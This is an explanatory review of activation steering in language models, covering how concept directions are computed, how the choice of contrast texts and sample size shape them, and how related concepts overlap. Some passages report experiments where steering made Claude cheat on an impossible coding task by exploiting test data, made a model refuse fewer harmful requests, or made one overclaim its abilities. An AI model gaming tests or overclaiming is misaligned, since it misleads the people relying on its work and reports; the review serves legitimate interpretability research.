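# Steering language models toward specific concepts, and how overlap between related concepts limits it

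## What a concept direction is and how steering uses it

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes as it writes, without changing the prompt or the model's trained weights. The person steering chooses a concept, such as warmth or pessimism, finds a direction in the space of these numbers that seems to represent it, and shifts the numbers in that direction at each word. If the direction represents the concept well, the text becomes warmer or more pessimistic. The method needs little computing power, and its strength is adjustable. A larger shift gives more of the concept, and a shift in the opposite direction gives less. Changing only the chosen concept is harder, because concepts that people consider related often have similar directions. A shift toward warmth may also make the text more empathetic or flattering.

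### From text to activations

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the language model replaces each token with a list of numbers that it learned in training. In GPT-2-XL, each list has 1,600 numbers. Each list then goes through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer computes something from the current list and the lists at earlier tokens, and adds the result to the current list. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

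The list of numbers for one token at one layer is an *activation*. The *residual stream* is the running activation that each layer reads from and adds to. Because layers add to this stream, a researcher can steer the model by adding another list of numbers to it. A list added after layer 13 is still part of the total at layer 14, and every later computation starts from the altered total.

A list of 1,600 numbers can also be treated as a point in a 1,600-dimensional space, or as a vector, which is an arrow from the origin to that point. The arrow has a length and a direction.

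### Why a concept might be a direction

The idea that concepts correspond to directions goes back to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that earlier systems learned for single words. In some embeddings, starting with the list for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near the list for "queen", which suggests that a single direction represents the change from male to female. The modern version of this idea is called the *linear representation hypothesis*. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits its current popularity to a 2022 definition by Elhage and colleagues, which says that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space.

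The linear representation hypothesis is still unproven, and how well the evidence supports it depends on how broadly it is stated. The claim that every concept is represented linearly has known counterexamples. Lee and colleagues list two: the days of the week, which lie in a circle in GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B, and the numbers in two-digit addition, which lie along a spiral in several other models. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, judges this strong version "almost certainly false". There is plenty of support for a weaker version, that some concepts are represented linearly, but it is nearly impossible to refute because a defender can always reply that the concept that failed was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to specify one concept, model, layer and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis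 Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of claims, which differ in which representations they count as the same.

Whether linear classifiers can read a concept from a model's activations can depend on how the concept is defined. In an experiment described in the survey, researchers trained a model on records of Othello games, then used linear classifiers to try to read the state of the board from its activations. The classifiers were right 62 to 75% of the time when distinguishing black discs from white ones, but 99% of the time when distinguishing the current player's discs from the opponent's. Researchers who tested only for colour would have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

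A space of 1,600 dimensions contains at most 1,600 directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, and a model presumably represents far more concepts than that. The usual explanation is *superposition*, which *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes as networks placing features along almost perpendicular directions, with some interference between them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives that the number of features can then be exponential in the number of neurons. Even unrelated concepts should therefore overlap a little.

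### Computing a direction and pushing along it

The simplest recipe for a concept direction is *difference-in-means*. A researcher collects texts that express the concept and *contrast texts* that do not, runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(concept texts) − mean(contrast texts)

The subtraction removes what the two sets have in common, such as their language or short-story format, and leaves all their differences in v, including unwanted ones.

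Steering then replaces each activation h, while the model generates, with a new one:

h′ = h + strength × typical activation length × (v scaled to length 1)

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) use this form with strengths of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. They take the typical activation length from the model's own unsteered answers at that layer. A strength of 0.25 therefore adds a vector a quarter as long as a typical activation, in any model or layer. Some earlier papers multiplied v by a coefficient without rescaling it, so a coefficient of 2 may represent different strengths in different papers.

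Take a toy model whose activations have only two entries. Two warm texts give (6, 7) and (8, 5), with mean (7, 6). Two cold texts give (9, 1) and (11, 3), with mean (10, 2). Then

v = (7, 6) − (10, 2) = (−3, 4)

The length of v is √(9 + 16) = 5, so v scaled to length 1 is (−0.6, 0.8). If activations in this model typically have a length of about 10, the push at strength 0.25 is 0.25 × 10 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.5, 2). Steering then moves an activation of (8, 6) to (6.5, 8).

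The standard measure of how closely two vectors align is the *cosine* of the angle between them, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Before the push, the cosine between the activation and the warmth direction is (−4.8 + 4.8) / 10 = 0. Afterwards it is 2.5 / 10.3, or about 0.24. Doubling the strength gives (5, 10) and a cosine of 0.45, which is slightly less than double because the push also lengthens the activation from 10 to 11.2.

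Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, examined this stretching of activations in seven models, using datasets on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. Classifiers given only an activation's direction identified the concepts about as well as classifiers given the full activation, while those given only its length did barely better than chance. So the concept is represented mostly by the direction. But length still affects how well the model works. Under strong steering, shrinking each activation back to its original length hurt the model's predictions of ordinary text more than letting it grow by a fifth.

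### Reading a concept and steering toward it

A direction can also be used to detect whether a concept is present in the text, by measuring how far the activation already points along that direction. A simple classifier that does this is called a *probe*. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

Researchers often evaluate such readings by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two new warm texts score 2 and −3 on the warmth direction, and two new cold texts score −2 and −5. The warm text scores higher in three of the four warm–cold pairs (the exception is −3 against −2), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require choosing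 a threshold.

A direction that reads a concept well may not steer it well, as *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) warned. A probe can show that information about the concept is present at some layer, but only an intervention can test whether later layers use it to produce the answer.

The clearest early numbers come from *Inference-Time Intervention*, in which Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B more truthful on questions that invite common misconceptions. Their score rewards answers that are both true and informative. The model scored 30.5% without steering and 31.2% when pushed in a random direction. Pushing along the direction the probe had learned gave 34.8%. Pushing along the difference between the mean activations of true and false answers gave 42.3%, even though the probe's direction was by construction better at telling true answers from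 false ones. Part of this advantage may come from how strong a push the model could tolerate, because Li and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each direction, and the best setting for difference-in-means also moved the model further from its normal behaviour. Still, the result is a good reason to prefer difference-in-means for steering, as most later work does.

### From one pair of prompts to a thousand concepts

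Several papers from 2023 established the basic approach. Li and colleagues intervened inside attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens, and chose the heads where probes best detected truthfulness. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, changed the residual stream using only two prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to the model's activations as it continued a new text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." They called the method *activation addition*. Zou and colleagues named the wider programme *representation engineering* and covered honesty, emotion and power-seeking, among many other topics.

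A direction computed from a single pair of prompts also captures incidental features of those prompts. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) instead averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair was one multiple-choice question that ended once with the letter of the answer showing a behaviour and once with the letter of its opposite. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding the direction for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Steering worked less well for sycophancy, where the average probability of the sycophantic answer fell from 0.63 to 0.60 with the direction added and to 0.56 with it subtracted. Large multipliers degraded the generated text. Braun later applied the same method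 to 36 behaviours and attributed its uneven results to behaviours that a single direction approximates poorly.

By 2026, researchers were using language models to write the example texts, and the number of directions grew as a result. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) computed vectors for 171 emotions, using a list from work at the AI company Anthropic, and Scherbakov and colleagues built directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts. One pair contrasts intellectual honesty about one's limits with overclaiming. Qwen3-8B said "I am the ultimate genius" when they steered it toward overclaiming at strength 0.5 and asked why anyone should prefer it to similar systems.

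### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike these methods, which start from a concept somebody has already named, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) starts from the activations. It is a network trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it also learns. Its first half turns the activation into a long list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. Its second half multiplies each dictionary direction by its coefficient and adds up the results. Training rewards a sum close to the original activation and penalises the use of many directions. Afterwards, people read the texts on which a direction is active and try to work out what it stands for. The best-known direction, from Claude 3 Sonnet, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and Lee and colleagues recount that increasing its coefficient made the model write about the bridge.

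SAEs are attractive because one training run yields a whole dictionary of features. However, Scherbakov and colleagues, who propose a competing method, cite several studies in which SAEs failed to recover a model's true features and did worse than simpler methods on practical tasks. The dictionary also may not contain an entry for the particular concept someone wants to steer toward, such as warmth.

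### Two concepts, one push

The toy model might also have a direction for empathy, (−0.8, 0.6), whose cosine with the warmth direction is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The push of (−1.5, 2), computed from the warmth direction alone, would then move an activation 2.5 units along the warmth direction and 2.4 units along the empathy direction. If the empathy direction were instead (0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to the warmth direction, the same push would not move the activation along it.

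Braun cites a finding by Zou and colleagues that steering a real model toward positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests. A change in a concept that the steering didn't target is called a *cross-effect*. But moving an activation along a concept's direction doesn't necessarily change the text, and a real activation has thousands of entries where the toy example has two, so there are many other pushes to try. It is still an open question whether steering can increase "warmth" without "empathy" if the two point almost the same way inside a model.

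## Choosing the contrast: what a concept's examples are compared with

To compute a direction for calm, a researcher collects calm texts and chooses a contrast to subtract. The concept's name doesn't determine the contrast, which could be anxious texts, sad texts, texts about every other emotion, or texts with no emotion. The resulting directions differ, sometimes greatly, but researchers may call any of them "the calm vector".

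### Several directions for calm

In a toy model, each activation has two entries. The first rises with *valence*, the psychologists' term for how pleasant an emotion is, and the second with *arousal*, their term for how agitated it is. Calm texts have a mean activation of (0.5, −1), which is mildly pleasant and not at all agitated. Anxious texts average (−0.5, 1) and sad texts (−0.7, −0.8). The mean of all emotions other than calm is (−0.5, 0), where the first entry is negative because this invented set has more unpleasant emotions than pleasant ones.

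| Contrast subtracted from calm | Resulting direction | Cosine with pure pleasantness, (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious | (1, −2) | 0.45 |
| Sad | (1.2, −0.2) | 0.99 |
| Mean of the other emotions | (1, −1) | 0.71 |

Subtracting anxious texts from calm ones gives a direction that mostly reduces agitation. Sad texts show about as little agitation as calm ones, so subtracting them instead cancels most of the agitation component and leaves mainly pleasantness. The cosine between these two directions is 1.6 / (2.24 × 1.22), or about 0.59, an angle of 54 degrees.

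Steering with calm-minus-anxious has a different result from steering with calm-minus-sad. Suppose the model is writing something excited, with an activation of (0.8, 0.9), and a researcher adds a vector of length 1. Adding it along calm-minus-anxious moves the activation to about (1.25, 0), which is pleasant and no longer agitated. Adding it along calm-minus-sad moves the activation to (1.79, 0.74), which is more pleasant than before and nearly as excited.

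Comparing emotional stories with neutral text creates a different problem, because the resulting direction also captures how emotional the text is in general. We can add this to the toy model as a third entry, with a value of 1 for calm and anxious stories and 0 for neutral text, which sits at (0, 0, 0). Calm minus anxious is now (1, −2, 0), because the third entry cancels. Calm minus neutral is (0.5, −1, 1), so steering along it also makes the text more emotional. Anxious minus neutral is (−0.5, 1, 1), and its cosine with calm minus neutral is only −0.11. The two emotions have exactly opposite valence and arousal, but these directions look almost unrelated because they share the third entry.

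### Subtracting the average emotion

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built emotion vectors for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 171 emotion words and 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence or a tenant who receives an eviction notice. For each emotion and topic, they had the model write 12 one-paragraph stories about a character feeling that emotion, which gave 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances. The researchers checked ten stories for each of 30 emotions by hand.

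They then recorded the residual stream at every layer and averaged it over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Averaging over an emotion's stories and subtracting the mean over emotions gave a first version of its vector:

v(calm) = mean(calm stories) − mean over all emotions

If the subtracted mean includes calm itself, the result has the same direction as calm minus the average of the other 170 concepts, but is 170/171 as long.

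The vectors sometimes responded to things that had nothing to do with emotion, so Sofroniew and colleagues added a cleaning step. They generated dialogues in which a person asks an AI for help and neither expresses any feeling, not even "I'd be happy to help". They computed the *principal components* of the activations on these dialogues, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. They kept the top components, enough to explain 50% of the variance, and removed from each emotion vector whatever lay along them:

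v′ = v − Σ (v · p) p, summed over the components p, each of length 1

If v is (1, −1, 0.5) and the only component is (0, 0, 1), projecting that component out of v gives v′ = (1, −1, 0). This step made the readings fluctuate less from token to token, but the researchers report that their qualitative findings also hold without it.

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* follows this work using two open models, nine stories per emotion, and 40 neutral stories. Its formula includes the projection but doesn't subtract the other emotions. Every vector therefore keeps whatever the emotional stories share with one another but not with the neutral ones, as in the toy model's third entry, so cosines from the two papers are not directly comparable.

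Even with the contrast fixed, "angry" can correspond to more than one direction. Sofroniew and colleagues also generated dialogues between a human and an AI, varying the two speakers' emotions independently. This let them compute an anger vector from either the angry speaker's turns or the other speaker's. The two kinds of vector were nearly perpendicular. The vectors from the original stories were closer to those for the speaker's own emotion.

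### Subtracting a named opposite

Scherbakov and colleagues define a direction for each pair of concepts rather than for each single concept. They drafted one or two sentences of guidance for each of their 1,036 pairs with the help of language models, then finalised the wording themselves. The guidance for genuine goal pursuit versus reward hacking describes one agent who works toward the intended objective and another who exploits the reward system to get credit without achieving it.

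The researchers give a language model a pair, a genre and a language, and ask it for ten setups, each with a protagonist and constraints. The model then writes two stories of 200 to 400 words from each setup, one for each pole of the pair, and both must follow the setup. Five languages, ten genres, ten setups and two generator models (Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) give 5 × 10 × 10 × 2 = 1,000 stories per pole, or 2,072,000 stories over both poles of 1,036 pairs. The corpus cost about $500, or 48 cents per pair. To extract a vector, the researchers discard the first 50 tokens of each story and compute the difference-in-means over the remaining tokens.

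The shared setup is meant to cancel unwanted differences. Suppose that setting a story in a hospital adds (2, 1) to its activation. If the calm and anxious versions take place in the same hospital, this addition disappears when we subtract one activation from the other. With independently written sets of stories, it disappears from the difference between the average activations only if hospitals are equally common in both sets.

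### Does the average emotion turn calm into cheerfulness?

Scherbakov and colleagues make two objections to Anthropic's construction. They argue that because most of the other emotions are negative, subtracting their mean from calm gives a vector that largely follows a general positive–negative axis instead of the specific contrast between calm and anxious, and whose meaning changes whenever the list of emotions changes. They also argue that because the stories are written independently, differences in topic, register and plot enter the vector, and projecting out neutral components only partly removes them. They give no measurements where they raise these objections, but the two papers contain enough information to check them roughly.

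By a rough count, more than 90 of the 171 words name unpleasant states, such as "afraid" and "worthless", and about 50 name pleasant ones. The rest, such as "surprised" and "nostalgic", could be either. The list therefore leans negative, though less than "most of them negative" might suggest.

How much this matters depends on how balanced the list is. If the toy set had been balanced, with a mean of (0, 0), subtracting the mean from calm would have given (0.5, −1), which has exactly the same direction as calm minus anxious. The problem therefore comes from the imbalance, not from using a mean, and it is most severe in small sets. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025), which replicates an earlier steering setup, uses six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise) and compares 500 sentences expressing one of them with 500 drawn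 at random from the other five. For joy, the contrast is four unpleasant emotions and surprise, so the direction almost inevitably represents pleasantness in general. Steering counted as successful if a classifier gave the desired emotion a score above 0.5. Because the set contains no other pleasant emotion, that test can't show whether the steered text was joyful or merely positive.

The evidence about Anthropic's own calm vector is mixed. Sofroniew and colleagues applied the model's output layer directly to each vector and listed the tokens it made most and least likely. The top five for calm include "relax" and a fragment of "leisure", but also "enjoyed" and "amusing", which look more like general pleasantness. The bottom five are swearing and fragments of "desperate", with nothing specifically about anxiety. But in one of their example transcripts, a user gushes about how excited they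 are to be talking to the AI. The happy vector is strongly active on both the user's message and the AI's more measured reply, while the calm vector is essentially active only on the reply. A vector for pure pleasantness would have been active on both. The researchers chose this transcript for display, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it suggests that the calm vector contains some low arousal, as the toy direction (1, −1) does.

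The objection about topic also needs qualifying, because every emotion in the Anthropic corpus has the same 100 topics and the same number of stories for each. The topics in the prompts therefore can't differ between emotions, but the events in the stories can. In one published story for "desperate", a man's childhood friend doesn't remember him, and the story includes a lawyer, a threatened arrest, a lost job and a wife who has left. A calm story on the same premise would presumably have none of these. The tokens that the desperate vector favours include "bankrupt", which describes a situation more than a feeling. Projecting out the main components of the neutral dialogues doesn't solve this, because it can only remove what varies among those texts, which are coding questions, factual questions and similar requests. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their vectors are "likely still afflicted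 by some dataset confounds".

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) matches its texts without naming an opposite for each emotion. The texts come in groups of six that describe the same scenario and event, each in a different emotion. Within each group, the researchers subtract the mean over all six, which removes what the scenario contributes and so answers the objection about topic. They then average each emotion over the groups, subtract the remaining overall mean and scale the result to length 1. Steering with these vectors produced the intended emotion in 91.22% of cases on held-out prompts, though this success rate doesn't show how much of each vector is general pleasantness.

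The objection about valence is also easy to test directly. Subtracting one mean-centred vector from another cancels the mean:

(calm − mean) − (anxious − mean) = calm − anxious

In the toy model, (1, −1) − (0, 1) = (1, −2). So anyone with a full set of emotion vectors can compute the direction for any pair by subtracting one vector from the other, and can compare the two kinds of calm using the same stories for both.

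### What a named opposite costs

Many concepts have several possible opposites, and the direction depends on which one is chosen. Scherbakov and colleagues discuss calm against anxious in their argument, but the steering example they display sets calm against fear. Excitement is also an opposite of calm, but unlike anxiety and fear, it is pleasant. In the toy model, calm minus excited is (0.5, −1) − (0.8, 0.9) = (−0.3, −1.9), and its cosine with calm minus sad is 0.01, so two directions for the same word can be nearly perpendicular. Other concepts, such as "nostalgic" and "surprised", which are both on Anthropic's list, have no clear opposite.

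Putting two concepts at the ends of one line also treats more of one as less of the other. An experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues suggests that this can be wrong even when the two have similar effects. They gave Claude a coding task whose tests no honest solution could pass, and counted how often it cheated by exploiting a pattern in the test data. Without steering, it cheated 30% of the time. Steering toward desperate or away from calm, each at a strength of 0.05, raised this to 100%. But steering away from calm produced outbursts in the transcripts, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT.", while steering toward desperate left no visible sign of emotion. A single vector for calm against desperate would have pushed along both directions at once, so the researchers could not have seen this difference.

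Contrasting a concept with its opposite doesn't remove general pleasantness either. Anxious texts are less pleasant than calm ones, so even the toy direction (1, −2) raises valence. The effect is visible in sample outputs from Scherbakov and colleagues. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B toward calm and away from fear at strength 0.5, and asked whether the future would be better or worse than today, the model's answer began "I'm excited to share that the future will be a collaborative and innovative journey". This is less fearful, but it isn't calm. Steering Qwen3-8B toward directness made it say that eating vegetables is not enjoyable and "just a biological necessity", while steering it toward indirectness made it praise them. These look more like shifts in approval than in calm or directness, but they are single answers from strong steering, so they don't show how common the problem is.

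The shared setup is probably the better half of Scherbakov and colleagues' proposal because it removes unwanted differences whichever contrast a researcher uses. Naming an opposite makes the vector's meaning clearer, but the vector then depends on that one choice instead of on a list. The vector's name is also misleading if it includes only the first half of the pair. The researchers list as a limitation that a strong reading on one of their vectors may come from "a nearby or correlated direction".

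### Contrasts that don't need stories

The multiple-choice pairs of Panickssery and colleagues match the texts even more closely than a shared setup does, because only the final answer letter differs. Topic and style are therefore unlikely to affect the difference. The effect of the letter itself cancels out as long as the behaviour is option A about as often as option B. The remaining difference depends on how the other option is worded. If the alternative to flattering agreement is a rude correction, the direction will include rudeness, whereas a polite correction would give a different direction.

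Prompt prefixes create a contrast by adding an instruction to some prompts and leaving it out of others. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) uses this method for a benchmark of 512 concepts in five classes: fears, personas, moods, experts in academic fields, and people who love a particular place. Each prompt asks the model for its thoughts on one of 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it." Half the prompts also begin with an instruction, for example to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. These are the positive examples, and the other half are the contrast.

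This method takes little effort and works for nearly any concept that fits in a sentence, but its contrast is the model's ordinary behaviour. The prefixed prompts add role-playing, fear and marriage. A direction that separates the two halves may contain all three, and one for fear of flying would share the first two. Using prompts about fear of flying as the contrast for fear of marriage would cancel the role-playing and the general fear. The benchmark measures whether steering produced the target concept in the answer, so a direction that also produced other fears could still pass.

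The benchmark comes from earlier work with *Recursive Feature Machines*, which replace the subtraction of means with a learned predictor. The algorithm fits a nonlinear function that separates the two sets of activations, then measures which changes to an activation would most alter the function's output. It gives those directions more weight and fits the function again. After several rounds, the direction to which the output is most sensitive becomes the concept direction. The contrast texts still matter, because the function learns to distinguish the positive examples from them, but other choices also affect the result. With the same prompts and algorithm, Davarmanesh and colleagues could steer Llama-3.1-8B toward 10% of the fears or 75% of them, depending on which token near the end of the prompt supplied the activations.

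Scherbakov and colleagues adapted their scoring from AxBench, a steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues. AxBench uses a language model to write positive texts, which contain a concept, and negative texts, which do not. The negative texts are closer to neutral text than to the concept's opposite. This avoids having to invent an opposite, but the steering direction can also capture whatever else the positive texts have in common.

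A researcher can also compare a concept with weaker degrees of itself. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) trained a Recursive Feature Machine to predict the star ratings (1 to 5) of Amazon appliance reviews from a model's activations. They then used the resulting direction to steer Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B while the models reviewed 100 "average" items. Adjusting the steering strength produced moderately positive and negative reviews as well as extreme ones. This method requires examples with graded labels, which are easy to find for product reviews but much harder to find for warmth or honesty.

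### Contrasting a concept with its neighbour

All these contrasts compare the concept with something quite different from it. If the aim is to raise calm without raising contentment, it seems natural to subtract contented texts instead. Suppose that in the toy model neutral text is at (0, 0), calm is at (0.5, −1), and contentment is close to calm, at (0.7, −0.6). A push of length 1 along calm minus neutral moves an activation 1 unit in the calm direction and 0.92 in the contentment direction. Calm minus contentment is (−0.2, −0.4), and a push of length 1 along it moves an activation 0.6 units in the calm direction and 0.24 in the contentment direction. The effect on contentment therefore falls from 92% of the effect on calm to 40%.

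The drawback is that subtracting contentment from calm removes everything the two emotions share, including most of what makes calm different from other states. For example, pushing an anxious activation at (−0.5, 1) by 2 units along calm minus anxious moves it to (0.39, −0.79), near calm. The same push along calm minus contentment moves it to (−1.39, −0.79), much closer to sad than to calm, because calm is a little less pleasant than contentment and the push exaggerates that difference. The calm minus contentment vector is also only a fifth as long as calm minus anxious, so the same random error in the averages can turn it much further, and a researcher would need more stories to estimate its direction accurately.

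No published experiment appears to have built steering directions this way for concepts such as warmth and empathy and compared them with directions built against an opposite. In one of the closest experiments, Beaglehole and colleagues contrasted Isaac Newton, the physicist, with Cam Newton, the American football player. Steering Llama-3.1-8B toward Isaac made it describe Cam Newton as an English mathematician, and steering it toward Cam made it answer "Was Newton born in America?" with Atlanta, Georgia. Directions extracted by two simpler methods gave muddled answers, including a claim that Newton invented baseball. However, the two men share little besides a surname, so this tests whether steering can separate two meanings of a name, which is easier than separating two similar meanings.

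Some of Scherbakov and colleagues' pairs are closer to the idea. An agent that solves a problem and one that only appears to solve it may behave alike for most of a story, so the subtraction should remove much of what they share. Another such contrast, from research on sycophancy, is between agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong. The experiment would need little new material for emotions. A researcher who already has vectors for calm and contentment from one set of stories could subtract one from the other, steer with the difference, and have judges rate the answers for both emotions.

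## How many examples are needed, and what else they carry

Eight stories per pole are often enough to build a vector that sorts most new stories correctly. But steering depends on the vector's direction, and eight stories are far too few to estimate that accurately. More stories reduce the random error in the direction, but they don't remove the effect of whatever else the stories on one side have in common, such as their vocabulary or their author's habits.

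### Sorting texts and fixing a direction

Scherbakov and colleagues measured both abilities for their 1,036 pairs of concepts. They drew N stories per pole, computed a vector from them, and used it to tell the two poles apart in held-out stories. They also computed a second vector from a separate sample and took the cosine between the two vectors. The ranges below span the medians for Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b.

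| Stories per pole | AUROC on held-out stories | Cosine between two independent vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 250, in matched pairs | not reported | 0.988–0.990 |
| 500, in matched pairs | not reported | 0.994–0.995 |

With eight stories per pole, two vectors for the same pair of concepts are typically more than 60 degrees apart, yet either one sorts new stories fairly well.

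A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the two poles are 4 units apart along the true direction, and the stories of each pole are normally distributed around their mean with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Sorting along the true direction then gives an AUROC of 0.998. For a vector whose cosine with the true direction is only 0.65, the gap between the poles shrinks to 0.65 × 4 = 2.6, but the spread stays at 1, so the AUROC falls only to 0.97. Independent errors in thousands of dimensions are almost certainly close to perpendicular, so a second vector with an equally large error would have a cosine of about 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 with the first. Real stories vary more in some directions than in others, and errors in the averages are largest in the directions where the stories vary most, which is probably why the measured AUROC at eight stories is lower than 0.97.

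The error shrinks predictably. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that if the concept examples stay fixed and a researcher draws N random contrast examples, the total variance of the difference-in-means vector is proportional to 1/N. The same holds when both sides are random samples of size N. If the error's squared length is c/N times that of the true direction, then

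cosine between two independent vectors ≈ N / (N + c)

Setting c to 11 reproduces the first two rows of the table, since 8/19 = 0.42 and 128/139 = 0.92. A c of about 2.8 fits the last two rows, giving 0.989 and 0.994. The values of c probably differ because Scherbakov and colleagues drew the two poles independently for the small samples, but kept each story together with its partner from the same setup for the large ones. By this estimate, a cosine of 0.99 takes about 1,100 unmatched stories per pole but only 280 matched ones. This supports their argument for shared setups, although partners also have the same language and genre, so the reduction doesn't come from the plot alone.

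Vectors built from other kinds of examples converge at different rates. Braun compared vectors from subsets of multiple-choice pairs with a reference vector from 500 pairs, repeating each comparison 25 times. For most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because a large reference set adds little error of its own.

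### What the error does to steering

Errors that barely affect sorting have a more direct effect on steering, because steering adds the whole vector to the activation. In the toy example, a push of length 1 along the vector with cosine 0.65 moves the activation 0.65 units in the intended direction and 0.76 units in directions unrelated to the concept.

Small samples also make related concepts look more distinct than they are. If the true directions of two concepts have a cosine of 0.9, vectors built independently from eight unmatched stories per pole would have a cosine of only about 0.9 × 0.42 = 0.38.

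*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested how sample size affects steering, using a "vegan" persona among other behaviours. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low steering coefficients, while vectors from larger datasets kept improving as the coefficient rose and allowed stronger steering before the text broke down. The raw difference between positive and negative examples shrank as the dataset grew, even though steering improved. The formula above predicts this, because random error lengthens the estimated vector and larger datasets reduce that error. With c = 11 and eight stories, the estimated vector is about one and a half times as long as the true one. A large difference between two small sets of examples is therefore not a sign of a good vector.

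Error can also come from features of the examples that have little to do with the concept. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to filter these out by passing the activations through an SAE, keeping the coefficients that differed most between the concept and contrast examples, and setting the others to zero. They then computed difference-in-means on the rebuilt activations. They measured success by how much steering increased the share of answers showing the desired behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, filtering raised this increase from 16 to 26 percentage points for sycophancy and from 14 to 22 for survival instinct. It also improved three of the other four concepts, but refusal fell from 34 to 32. The smaller gains may be chance, because these figures take the best of four filter settings for each concept,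 and with 50 test prompts a single answer is worth two percentage points. Amplifying the discarded features instead usually made steering less successful, which is better evidence that those features were doing harm.

### Concepts that need more stories

Some concepts converge much more slowly than others, and the ranking is nearly the same in all three of Scherbakov and colleagues' models. The slowest 5% of pairs in every model included egoism against altruism, truthfulness against lying, loyalty against betrayal, and goal alignment against goal misgeneralization (pursuing a proxy instead of the true objective). Classical moral dilemmas also converged slowly, while contrasts between leadership styles and between uniformity and diversity converged quickly.

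Pairs tend to be slow when the stories for their two poles contain similar words. The similarity of word frequencies between the two sets of stories was enough to distinguish the 52 slowest pairs from the 52 fastest with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. In the formula, a small true difference between the poles makes c larger.

A researcher can identify slow concepts with eight stories per pole. Across the 1,036 pairs, the AUROC of a vector built from that many stories had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.82 with how closely vectors from separate sets of 250 pairs agreed. A high AUROC at 128 stories is less informative because nearly every pair scores close to 1 by then.

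### New languages, genres and writers

Random samples from one pool of stories share any systematic bias in that pool, so close agreement between them doesn't rule it out. Scherbakov and colleagues tested for such bias by leaving out all the stories in one language, in one genre, or by one of the two generator models. They built a vector from the remaining stories, used it to sort the omitted ones, and compared its direction with that of a vector built from the omitted stories.

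| Omitted group | AUROC on that group | Cosine with the group's own vector |
|---|---|---|
| One of five languages | 0.997–0.999 | 0.947–0.959 |
| One of ten genres | 0.999–1.000 | 0.914–0.920 |
| One of two generators | 0.993–0.998 | 0.865–0.873 |

The vectors sorted the omitted stories almost perfectly, but their directions differed from those of the omitted groups' own vectors. Sampling error explains little of the difference between generators. With about 500 matched pairs from each, sampling error alone would give a cosine near 0.99, but the observed cosine was 0.87.

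Part of each direction therefore depends on which generator wrote the stories. Suppose each generator's vector is the sum of a shared part and a specific part, and the two specific parts are equally long and perpendicular to each other and to the shared part. A cosine of 0.87 then means that 13% of each vector's squared length is specific to its generator. Averaging the two vectors would reduce this to about 7%, and including more generators would reduce it further. Steering adds the specific part along with the shared one, and the specific part could reflect stock phrases, recurring plots, or a different interpretation of the concept.

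The language of the stories has a smaller effect on the concept vector. Scherbakov and colleagues took the difference between poles in the Mandarin stories and subtracted the average difference in the other four languages. The remainder was 9 to 12% as long as the full concept vector and was partly shared across concepts.

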